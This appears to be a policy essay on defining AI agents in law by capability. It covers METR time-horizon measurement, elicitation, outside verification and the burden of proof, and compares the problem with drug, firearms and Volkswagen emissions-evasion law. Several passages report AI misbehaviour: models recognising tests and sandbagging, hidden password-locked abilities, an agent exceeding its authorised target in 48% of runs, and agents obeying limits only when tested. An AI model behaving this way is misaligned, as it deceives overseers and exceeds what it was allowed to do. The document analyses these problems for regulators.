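| 50% | 137 minutes | Yes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | No |
| 99% (extending the same curve) | About half a minute | No |

A statute that omitted the success rate would let whoever ran the test determine the result. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

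"Half the time" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that an agent succeeds in half its attempts at each task or that it reliably succeeds at half the tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, repeated runs of one system on one task all passed or all failed, compared with the 60% or so they would expect if each run were independent. The horizon therefore indicates roughly what share of tasks of a given length an agent can do. It is weak evidence that the agent can do one particular task, such as breaking into a hospital's payroll system, so a legislature worried about break-ins should test for them directly.

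### Error bars

In November 2026, METR published results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

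METR needed longer tasks because its existing ones were too short to measure the best models reliably. Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR labelled any result above 16 hours unreliable. It estimated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts the estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

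The intervals leave out some of the uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, reworks METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. If METR's testers were faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time hardly changes in any of these variations. That is reassuring for people who forecast trends but little help to a court that has to decide about one system on one date.

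A few tasks can also shift the result. *How to game the METR plot* examines Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes in 2025 even though it succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

The scale is less informative between about 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that human time hardly predicts difficulty for AI. An agent can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A legal limit of ten minutes would separate systems that are nearly equal in ability. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes also falls in this range, so the accuracy of the calculation above depends on METR's assumption of a straight line.

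The type of task matters even more. METR's November update included work that calls for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result from Epoch AI, which gave six models its own office work and found that none met its standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's own data on tasks inside the company.

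This is a strong objection to a law that uses time horizons to define "advanced" agents in general. It is weaker for hacking, where success is easy to check because the agent either gets into the server or doesn't.

### The setup and the number of attempts

A score depends on the tasks and the testing software as well as on the model. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Every estimate changed somewhat, though most of the new ones were within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). The models were the same, so one close to a legal limit could have crossed it just because the test had changed.

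A single setting, such as whether the model can write out its reasoning before it answers, can matter much more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the 50% horizon without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about a working week in METR's tests. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the difference in tasks alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

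A tester must also decide how often a system has to succeed to count as having a capability. GPT-5 succeeded at least once on about two-thirds of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, but it succeeded every time on only about one-third.

Which figure a law should use depends on the harm. A hospital that relies on an agent to check drug doses needs it to be right every time, so the lower figure is the relevant one. An attacker needs to get in only once. If an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into a server on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Repeated runs on METR's tasks show that real attempts are not fully independent, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, a test for dangerous abilities should allow many attempts and set a low required success rate, because a 50% or 80% threshold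 would miss a system that succeeds once in twenty tries.

### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test, through prompts, tools or further training. METR does this on a small practice set of tasks, where staff choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability, such as tool calls in the wrong format. They then run the agent on a separate, larger set, for about 1,000 runs in all. They also check whether the agent had enough computing budget and look for cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

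Careless elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, which benefits a developer that wants to stay outside a law. A successful test is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. An agent that breaks into a test server has the ability to do so, but one that fails may have been held back by a poor scaffold. Similarly, an inspector who finds no targeting software on a drone may have missed it.

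Even an honest result can soon be out of date. In 2024 John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo real bug reports from public software projects. It fixed 1.3% of the bugs when a program retrieved relevant files and put them in the prompt. It fixed 12.5% with SWE-agent, a scaffold that let it open and edit files and run tests. The gain required no change to the model, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed such improvements in 2023 and found that most were equivalent to at least a fivefold increase in training compute.

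A regulator can respond by retesting at intervals, or by adding a safety margin so that the law also covers systems close to the limit. Retesting costs money, and the regulator learns of a change only when the results arrive. A margin covers systems that may never become dangerous. The FRONTIER Act requires a new public report when a developer makes a "substantial modification", which can include adding a feature or releasing the weights, but the developer makes no modification when someone else publishes a better scaffold.

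### When a model recognises a test

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, even without conscious suspicion. Their training data includes text about AI evaluations, and a prompt that mentions an invented company and an oddly tidy server resembles that text more than it resembles ordinary work. The model's output may then differ from what it would produce on a real network.

A model might avoid forbidden actions in a test and take them later, or it might do badly on a test of a dangerous task that it could perform elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Carmakers who cheated on emissions tests had to program their engines to do it, but a model can learn such behavior in training without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's assessment of its own models, lists among its limitations that models' awareness of being tested may be more prevalent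 than the company believes.

The problem is worst for laws about conduct. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. A regulator enforcing a law against "actions outside its authorisation" would need to measure something close to this, and the improvement may well be real. But GPT-6 Astra could also have scored zero because it recognised the test, and OpenAI designed both the test and the model.

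Testers can make tasks more realistic or search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Further training may work better for revealing hidden abilities. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to conceal an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good examples often restored the ability. Outside testers can use this method only if the developer lets them retrain the model, so the quality of their proof depends partly on that access.

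### The June 2026 executive order

The US executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) defines a frontier model by what it can do, though only for a voluntary scheme. President Trump signed it as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The order does not specify any amount of training compute.

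Developers can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that the White House hosted AI companies on 4 August to discuss the framework.

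There are good reasons to keep the test secret. If the tasks were public, they would end up in training data and models could score well by repeating known answers. A developer could also tune a model to fall just short of the threshold. But because the test is secret, a developer can't run it and has to rely on the NSA's answer. The order creates no legal right that a company could use to challenge that answer in court.

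The secret threshold is tolerable because coverage carries no compulsory duties. The order says its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order, however, the Commerce Department used other powers to require licences for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. If Congress attached fines or prison terms to a definition like this one, a secret threshold would be very hard to defend.

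A legislature could publish the kinds of task, the success rate, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the permitted scaffolds but keep the tasks themselves secret, as an examination board publishes its syllabus but not its questions. A developer could then build its own version of the test and get a fair idea of the result. It still could not know the result before training, as it can know whether it will exceed a limit on training compute, so the duties would have to start when the result arrives.

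### Who tests, and with what access

METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to a working model of outside verification. In October 2026, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, followed in November by a deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The US House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would give verifiers stronger rights than METR had.

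| | October review | November assessment | FRONTIER Act verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | Extensive non-public data | Unredacted records, staff and systems |
| Developer's control over the report | Could veto or redact it; did neither | Could redact non-public information | Verifier sends it to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time |
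| Frequency | Once | Once | At least every six months |

Jurkovic and colleagues based the October review only on Anthropic's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. They started before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators and did not have that access. They could check Anthropic's reasoning but not whether Anthropic had left out an inconvenient test.

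METR had more access for the November assessment, but Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose the removal, but readers still have to take much of its conclusion on trust.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR itself has disclosed the ties. Its willingness to publish unwelcome findings is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't give METR authority over a company, which can stop inviting an evaluator it dislikes.

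The bill's licensing scheme would partly fix this. To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its benchmarks, its methods and a plan for keeping them up to date. A Commerce Department official must revoke the licence if new technology makes those methods obsolete. Requiring up-to-date methods is sensible given how quickly METR's old suite became inadequate. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the longest time horizon more than triples between half-yearly reports.

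The official must also revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier found the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This rule discourages leniency, though it may also encourage verifiers to list every conceivable fault to protect themselves. Developers can still choose among licensed verifiers and may look for a lenient one.

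Under the bill, protection is acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier has to judge more than whether the model has a certain ability. Two competent verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risk.

### Who has to prove it

When tests leave room for doubt, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. For example, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Suppose either side must prove its case with the confidence that the interval represents.

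| Legal limit | If the government must prove the model is above it | If the developer must prove the model is below it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Covered | Covered |
| 8 hours | Not covered | Covered |
| 40 hours | Not covered | Covered |
| 80 hours | Not covered | Not covered |

If the legal limit is anywhere between 5.3 and 66 hours, the measurement can't show whether the system is above or below it, so the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. Better tests would narrow that range, but the strongest models tend to have the widest ranges because few test tasks are hard enough for them.

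The burden of proof also matters when the evidence isn't numerical. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. That finding would have counted against Anthropic if the law had required it to prove its case, but it would not have helped a government that had to prove the risk was high, since flaws in Anthropic's argument are not evidence of danger.

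A developer and a tester can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, even one the developer wrote. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the Risk Report and much other internal data, so a lack of access does not fully explain the disagreement.

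There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the developer, which has the model, the logs and the staff who know how to get the best performance from it. But nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability, because a better scaffold might always reveal it, so a developer held to that standard could never release anything. The EU's rebuttable presumption of systemic risk reduces the problems of placing the burden entirely on either side. A capability law could similarly shift the burden to the developer once a model comes within a stated distance of the limit.

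### Medicines and aircraft

Supporters of capability rules can reply that governments already regulate dangerous products by testing what they do. Since 1962, US law has required drug companies to show that a new medicine is effective as well as safe before they sell it. An airliner's wing must bear, for three seconds, one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. The maker of an aircraft with more than 44 seats must show that everyone can get out within 90 seconds using half the exits. These rules don't depend on a drug's molecular structure or a wing's material, and they have survived major changes in both. Representative Lieu has compared the AI Kill Switch Act to car crash testing, although that bill requires a way to shut systems down and doesn't require them to pass a test before sale.

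Tests of function can support strict and lasting laws, even when the evidence is statistical, as they do for drugs and airliners. But every new drug and airliner needs approval, so the manufacturer knows from the start that the law applies, and testing determines only whether the product passes. A law on "agents that can hack" would use the test to determine whether the law applies at all. The FRONTIER Act is closer to drug approval, because training compute and company size determine who is covered before any verifier runs a test.

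AI systems also differ from aircraft wings because they can gain capabilities when someone writes a new program for them, and they may behave differently when they are being tested. Medicines are a closer match, since patients in a trial differ from the people who later take the drug, and doctors find new uses that nobody tested. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, because longer use raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Drug regulators therefore keep collecting reports after approval, and AI regulators would need to do the same.

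Regulators take a risk when they let the maker do much of the testing. The US Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of its work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Flight control software that could push the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the agency had not known enough about the software to assess it independently.

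The long testing periods in these industries are the hardest part to copy. A drug trial can take years because the company expects to sell the medicine for decades. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so a regulator that took even six months over each test would often finish after the developer had replaced the model.

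## How people get round each kind of definition: drug, firearms and emissions law

Drug sellers, gun makers and carmakers have spent decades changing their products to escape legal definitions, some based on a product's make-up and others on its function. Courts and government agencies have recorded these efforts. The same methods would work against laws on AI agents, and would often cost less because they involve rewriting software instead of retooling a factory.

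### Drug lists and the compounds that follow

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 is a product-based law that lists the substances it controls, including some chemical families. In April 2010 the government banned the stimulant mephedrone and a family of related chemicals. Sellers switched to naphyrone, which has a similar effect but fell outside the ban's definition of that family, and the government banned it in July. Each addition to the list took scientific advice and a vote in Parliament, so sellers could change the recipe faster than the government could update the list. Nvidia could likewise redesign a chip faster than officials could rewrite a threshold.

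China used to control fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that acts on the same brain receptors as heroin, by listing individual versions of the drug. On 1 May 2019 it began to control them as a class, defined as any molecule that a chemist could get by replacing certain parts of fentanyl with other groups of atoms. Like the general formulas for Novichok agents, the definition covers drugs that nobody has made yet, provided they keep the same basic skeleton.

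US authorities soon found much less finished fentanyl arriving directly from China. But Chinese suppliers sold ingredients to groups in Mexico, which made the drug there. This shows how suppliers can avoid a ban on a finished product by selling its ingredients. US deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 71,000 in 2021, but the rise is poor evidence against the definition because the pandemic and other changes in the drug trade also contributed.

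Nitazenes are another family of synthetic opioids, which a Swiss company first made in the 1950s. Some are stronger than fentanyl. Their core chemical structure differs from fentanyl's, so the fentanyl class did not cover them, and they spread in Europe and North America after 2019. China's control of the fentanyl class probably made nitazenes more attractive to suppliers without being the only reason they spread, since one had reached European buyers by April 2019, before the control took effect. China added nitazenes to its controls as a class in July 2025.

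A function-based rule could have covered both families by banning anything that activates the opioid receptor. It would also have covered loperamide, a common diarrhoea medicine that acts on the same receptor in the gut, so legislators would have needed a list of exceptions.

### Britain's ban by effect

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines the substances it bans by what they do. It covers any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it", meaning one that affects mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs on the 1971 list are exempt. The Act bans making and supplying such substances for their effects, but possessing them for personal use is a crime only in prison and other places of custody. According to the Court of Appeal in *R v Chapman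 & Ors* (2017), Parliament chose this approach because listing drugs was cumbersome and encouraged makers to alter their drugs slightly to keep them legal.

The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compares the periods before and after the Act took effect in May 2016. "New substances" here mainly means the drugs shops had sold as "legal highs".

| Measure | Before | After |
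|---|---|---|
| People aged 16 to 59 who used new substances in the past year, England and Wales | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| People aged 16 to 24 who did so | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| People aged 16 to 59 who used nitrous oxide in the past year | 2.3% (2013/14) | 2.4% |
| Substances identified in the UK for the first time | 8 | 8 |
| Adults in treatment for new substances in English prisons and other secure settings | 3,609 | 4,816 |
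| Deaths involving new substances, England and Wales | 42 | 30 |
| Deaths involving new substances, Scotland | 125 | 304 |

The clearest change was in open selling. Within six months, police had identified 332 retailers that no longer sold the drugs, and 31 "head shops", which specialise in drug-related goods, had shut. Of 104 British websites that had sold them, 85 closed, stopped selling or moved to the EU. Some sites held clearance sales or warned customers in the days beforehand, which links the change closely to the Act. But authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland had already stopped most shop sales using existing trading law.

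The Act probably reduced use as well. Overall use of other illegal drugs hardly changed, so the fall was not part of a general decline. The fall was concentrated among people who admitted taking other illegal drugs, so it is unlikely that people had simply become less willing to admit breaking the law. Prices rose, and street dealers took over much of the trade. The Act also covered nitrous oxide (laughing gas), but use of it did not fall. This may be because caterers could still buy small canisters of it for whipping cream.

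The figures on deaths are much weaker evidence. A fall from 42 to 30 could easily be chance. Deaths involving etizolam, a sedative, made up most of the rise in Scotland, and most of the people who died had also taken other drugs, such as heroin or methadone. Some improvements also began before the Act took effect, so it cannot fully explain them. Calls to the National Poisons Information Service about new substances fell by 31% in the year before the Act took effect and by 69% in the year after. In December 2016 the government also moved a large group of synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis, onto the 1971 list, so later changes cannot all be attributed to the 2016 Act.

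Burgess's (2021) law thesis, *An evaluation of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, judges the Act more harshly. Deaths in England and Wales halved and then returned to their earlier level, while Scottish deaths reached 575 in 2018. Burgess concludes that the drugs became more harmful per user and that the Act failed vulnerable groups such as prisoners and homeless people. The criticism about prisons is well founded, because the number of prisoners in treatment rose by a third even though the Act had made possession in prison a crime. The later deaths are a less reliable guide to the Act's effect, because Burgess's figures include drugs on the 1971 list, which etizolam joined in June 2017.

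Parliament also wanted the Act to stop chemists from redesigning drugs to stay ahead of legislators, and in this it seems to have failed. The number of newly identified substances did not fall from eight a year, though that is too few to draw firm conclusions from. The Home Office suggests that makers still design drugs to stay off the 1971 list, which carries heavier penalties, and, because they sell worldwide, to avoid other countries' lists. A function-based law in one country does little to discourage redesign if the product's other markets still use lists.

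### Proving a psychoactive effect

A new molecule no longer makes a drug legal to sell under the new Act, but prosecutors still depend on chemistry. A laboratory has to match the suspect substance to a reference sample, and someone must have tested that compound's effect. If the compound is new, the police have to commission tests before they can decide whether to prosecute, which can delay the case.

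Nitrous oxide can be a medicine in a surgery and an illegal drug at a festival, so its legal status depends partly on its purpose. Chemistry World's *Nitrous oxide causes UK drug law confusion* reports that judges at Southwark and Taunton treated the gas as an exempt medicine, which led to acquittals. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in four other cases in November 2017. Dentists use the gas as an anaesthetic, but these defendants had balloons for inhaling it and canisters made for whipping cream. One of them, Sonny Chapman, said he needed the gas for his small catering business, but police had found 13,800 canisters in his storage unit. As under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the quantity and equipment helped to show what the holder intended.

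The defendants also offered a paper by David Nutt, a professor of neuropsychopharmacology, who argued that only a brain-imaging study could prove that the gas acts directly on the brain. The court replied that the law does not require such a study.

Whether an effect had to be direct mattered more for poppers. The ACMD, the council that advises the British government on drugs, describes them in *Alkyl nitrites* (2024) as liquids whose vapour gives a short high when inhaled and relaxes smooth muscle, especially in blood vessels. In *Minister Bradley to Professor Les Iversen* (2016), written two months before the Act took effect, Karen Bradley accepted the council's view that only direct effects counted. The Court of Appeal took the opposite view in 2018, according to a letter from the ACMD (2024). A shopkeeper selling the same product under the same definition had therefore apparently been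 acting lawfully in 2016 and unlawfully in 2018. Measham, McCormack and colleagues report in *Poppers, the Politics of Exemption and the Characteristics of Poppers Users* that the council recommended a special exemption in 2024, because gay and bisexual men use poppers to reduce the risk of injury during sex.

The government also kept using the 1971 list, and added nitrous oxide to it in November 2023, which made simple possession of the gas a crime. Britain therefore has a broad ban and a list of substances subject to stricter rules, a design similar to that of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

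### Bump stocks and "a single function of the trigger"

Since 1934, US law has defined a machine gun by what it does: it automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether this phrase covered a semi-automatic rifle fitted with a bump stock.

A semi-automatic rifle fires once each time the shooter pulls the trigger, then holds its hammer back until the shooter releases the trigger. A bump stock is a casing that lets the rest of the rifle slide back and forth. Recoil pushes the rifle back and the trigger away from the shooter's stationary finger, so the trigger resets. The shooter's other hand keeps pushing the rifle forward, so the trigger hits the finger and the rifle fires again. An ordinary person can fire about 60 rounds a minute without the device and 400 to 800 with it. The M16, a military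 machine gun, fires 700 to 950.

The federal firearms agency (ATF) had concluded more than ten times that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. In October 2017 a gunman used bump stocks to kill 58 people and wound more than 500 at a concert in Las Vegas. ATF reversed its position the next year and ordered owners to destroy or surrender the devices.

The court struck down ATF's rule by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that each shot is a separate function of the trigger, however quickly one follows another, because the trigger resets before every shot. It added that the firing was not automatic, because the shooter has to keep pushing the rifle forward. The dissenters read "function of the trigger" as the shooter's act of starting the firing. In their view, someone who pulls once and maintains pressure is doing the same thing as someone holding down the trigger of an M16.

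The majority answered that, by this reasoning, any semi-automatic rifle would be a machine gun, because a shooter can get the same bouncing motion by hooking a finger through a belt loop. The dissent replied that doing so takes far more strength and skill. Justice Samuel Alito, who voted with the majority, accepted that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. He thought the court had to follow the text and that Congress could amend the law.

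The phrase sounds functional, but it describes one mechanism, the movement of a trigger, instead of the rapid fire that worried Congress. The majority pointed out that Congress could have used the rate of fire. A limit of 400 rounds a minute would cover the bump stock, but if it applied to any rifle that can be fired that fast, it might also cover an ordinary rifle, which a skilled shooter can fire rapidly using a belt loop. After the shooting, members of Congress proposed banning devices designed "to accelerate the rate of fire", but none of the bills became law. That wording would not cover an ordinary rifle, but it could cover the lighter triggers that some sport shooters fit.

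The 1934 law, as later amended, also has a clause against evasion, which covers any part "designed and intended" for converting a weapon into a machine gun. The clause covers an auto sear, a small component that keeps a rifle firing while the shooter holds the trigger back. It did not cover the bump stock, because on the majority's reading a rifle fitted with one was still not a machine gun. Adding a clause on parts doesn't fix a main definition that is too narrow. Laws that copy the definition can have the same gap. David Pucino, a lawyer at a gun control group, told the ABA Journal that the ruling could endanger bump stock bans in a handful of states whose laws mirror the federal wording, though probably not most other state bans.

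### Gun kits and the word "readily"

The Supreme Court's March 2025 decision in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* concerned guns sold unfinished. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires commercial sellers to hold a licence, put serial numbers on firearms and check buyers' backgrounds. Some companies sold kits of pistol parts in which the frame needed a little more work, and treated the kits as outside the law. Buyers drilled a few holes, removed some plastic and assembled a gun with no serial number. Police sent about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

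The US Gun Control Act of 1968 covers a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. In 2022 ATF issued a rule applying this definition to some gun kits, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. A person who had never seen one of these kits, "Buy Build Shoot", completed it in 21 minutes with common tools. The court rejected only the challengers' claim that the law could never cover a kit. It did not decide how much work a kit can require before it stops being a firearm.

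The word "readily" set no number for the companies to design around, such as a minimum of eight holes to drill. Under its rule, ATF instead considers the time, skill, tools and cost involved. The drawback is that a supplier of rough metal castings can't be sure how much work to leave undone to stay outside the law. The challengers also argued that, because the machine gun law uses similar words ("readily restored"), a broad reading might classify millions of lawfully owned AR-15s, a popular type of semi-automatic rifle, as machine guns. The government told the court that it did not read the law that way.

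### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software could recognise an official emissions test. In the laboratory, a car's wheels turn on rollers, the steering wheel stays still and the speed follows a published pattern. When the software detected these conditions, it ran the pollution controls properly. It cut them back on the road, where US regulators found that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

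US rules already banned such software as a "defeat device". The definition covers any design element that makes emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can normally expect, with exceptions for purposes such as protecting the engine from damage. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017. Its cars had stayed on sale for years because official tests took place mainly in laboratories, where the software worked as Volkswagen intended. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them.

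In Europe, several carmakers used the exception for engine protection to get round emissions law. They reduced their cars' pollution controls in cool weather and said that this prevented wear. In 2020 the EU's highest court rejected ordinary wear as a justification. The EU had by then added a road test, which is harder for a car's software to recognise but less precise, since traffic and weather vary. To allow for this, regulators at first let cars emit on the road up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

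### The same routes for AI agents

Suppose a law covers any AI system that chooses its own tool calls and changes live accounts or files "without a person approving each action". For each method, the table gives one way to get round that law and wording that would prevent it.

| Method | Version for agents | Wording that would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing around the words | A person approves every step without reading it | An approval counts only if the person could see the action's likely effects and took time to assess them |
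| Splitting the product | One firm sells a planner and another sells a tool-runner | Components that their makers design or market for use together as an agent count as an agent |
| Selling it incomplete | The seller delivers the agent with its tools switched off | A system counts if a buyer can readily give it these functions with settings, parts or instructions from the seller |
| Passing only the test | The agent keeps to its limits only when it detects a test | Safeguards must work about as well in ordinary use as they do in official tests |

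If a law defines agents by whether a person approves each action, vendors could use an approval button to get round it, much as bump stocks let rifle owners get round the definition of a machine gun. If a coding agent proposes two hundred commands and the programmer keeps a finger on the Enter key, the log shows two hundred approvals. A court that reads the words as the majority did in *Cargill* would find that a person approved each action. Requiring time to assess each command would prevent this, but it would also rule out approvals by an experienced programmer who recognises a routine command at a glance. A minimum time would be easier to prove from a log, but the vendor could then add a timer that releases each command after ten seconds, whether or not anyone is looking.

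The law could instead ignore approvals, as the EU's draft guidelines do when they classify hiring software. Companies would then have no reason to add a pointless approval button. But the law would also cover companies whose staff do read every command, and would give them less reason to keep reading them.

The planner in the table takes a task and returns a list of commands as text. The tool-runner carries out any list it receives and sends back the results. Neither product both chooses actions and carries them out, so neither meets the definition, but a customer can connect them in a few minutes. US machine gun law addresses this kind of workaround broadly, by also covering a combination of parts from which someone can assemble the weapon, if one person has them all. An equivalent rule for agents would cover nearly every programmer, since a laptop with a command line and a chatbot subscription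 would be enough.

If the rule covered only components that their makers design or market for use together, it would not apply to most programmers. It would still cover a volunteer who publishes a free connector between two popular products. It would not cover a planner and a tool-runner that each have many other uses, unless the law put the duty on the customer who connects them.

The word "readily" brings AI systems sold with their tools switched off under the definition, as it did gun kits. Turning on a setting takes seconds and installing a connector takes minutes. A competent programmer can write a basic scaffold in an afternoon, so a law that counted an afternoon's work as "readily" would treat every chat model available through an API as an agent. The phrase "can easily be modified" in the early summary of the superintelligence ban had this problem. The wording in the table counts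 only what the seller provides, much as the gun kit came with most of its parts already made. It would still cover a school that buys a chat-only version and never turns on the tools. To avoid this, the law could impose the seller's duties at the sale and the user's duties only when someone switches the tools on. A company that hosts the agent can record when this happens, but the maker of an open-weight model can't.

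A ban on features "designed" to detect tests would cover Volkswagen's software but not a model that had learned the same behaviour in training. The wording in the table applies whatever the cause, so it would penalise even a developer who had worked hard to prevent the behaviour. It would also penalise companies that openly give vetted customers weaker safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, unless the law exempted differences that the developer had disclosed and the regulator had tested separately.

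Enforcing it would require an equivalent of the road test. A regulator could compare an agent's test results with a sample of logs from real customers, but those logs may contain private emails, medical records or a company's source code. Someone would have to remove that material before an inspector read the logs, and if the developer did this itself, it could also remove evidence that the agent behaved differently in real use.
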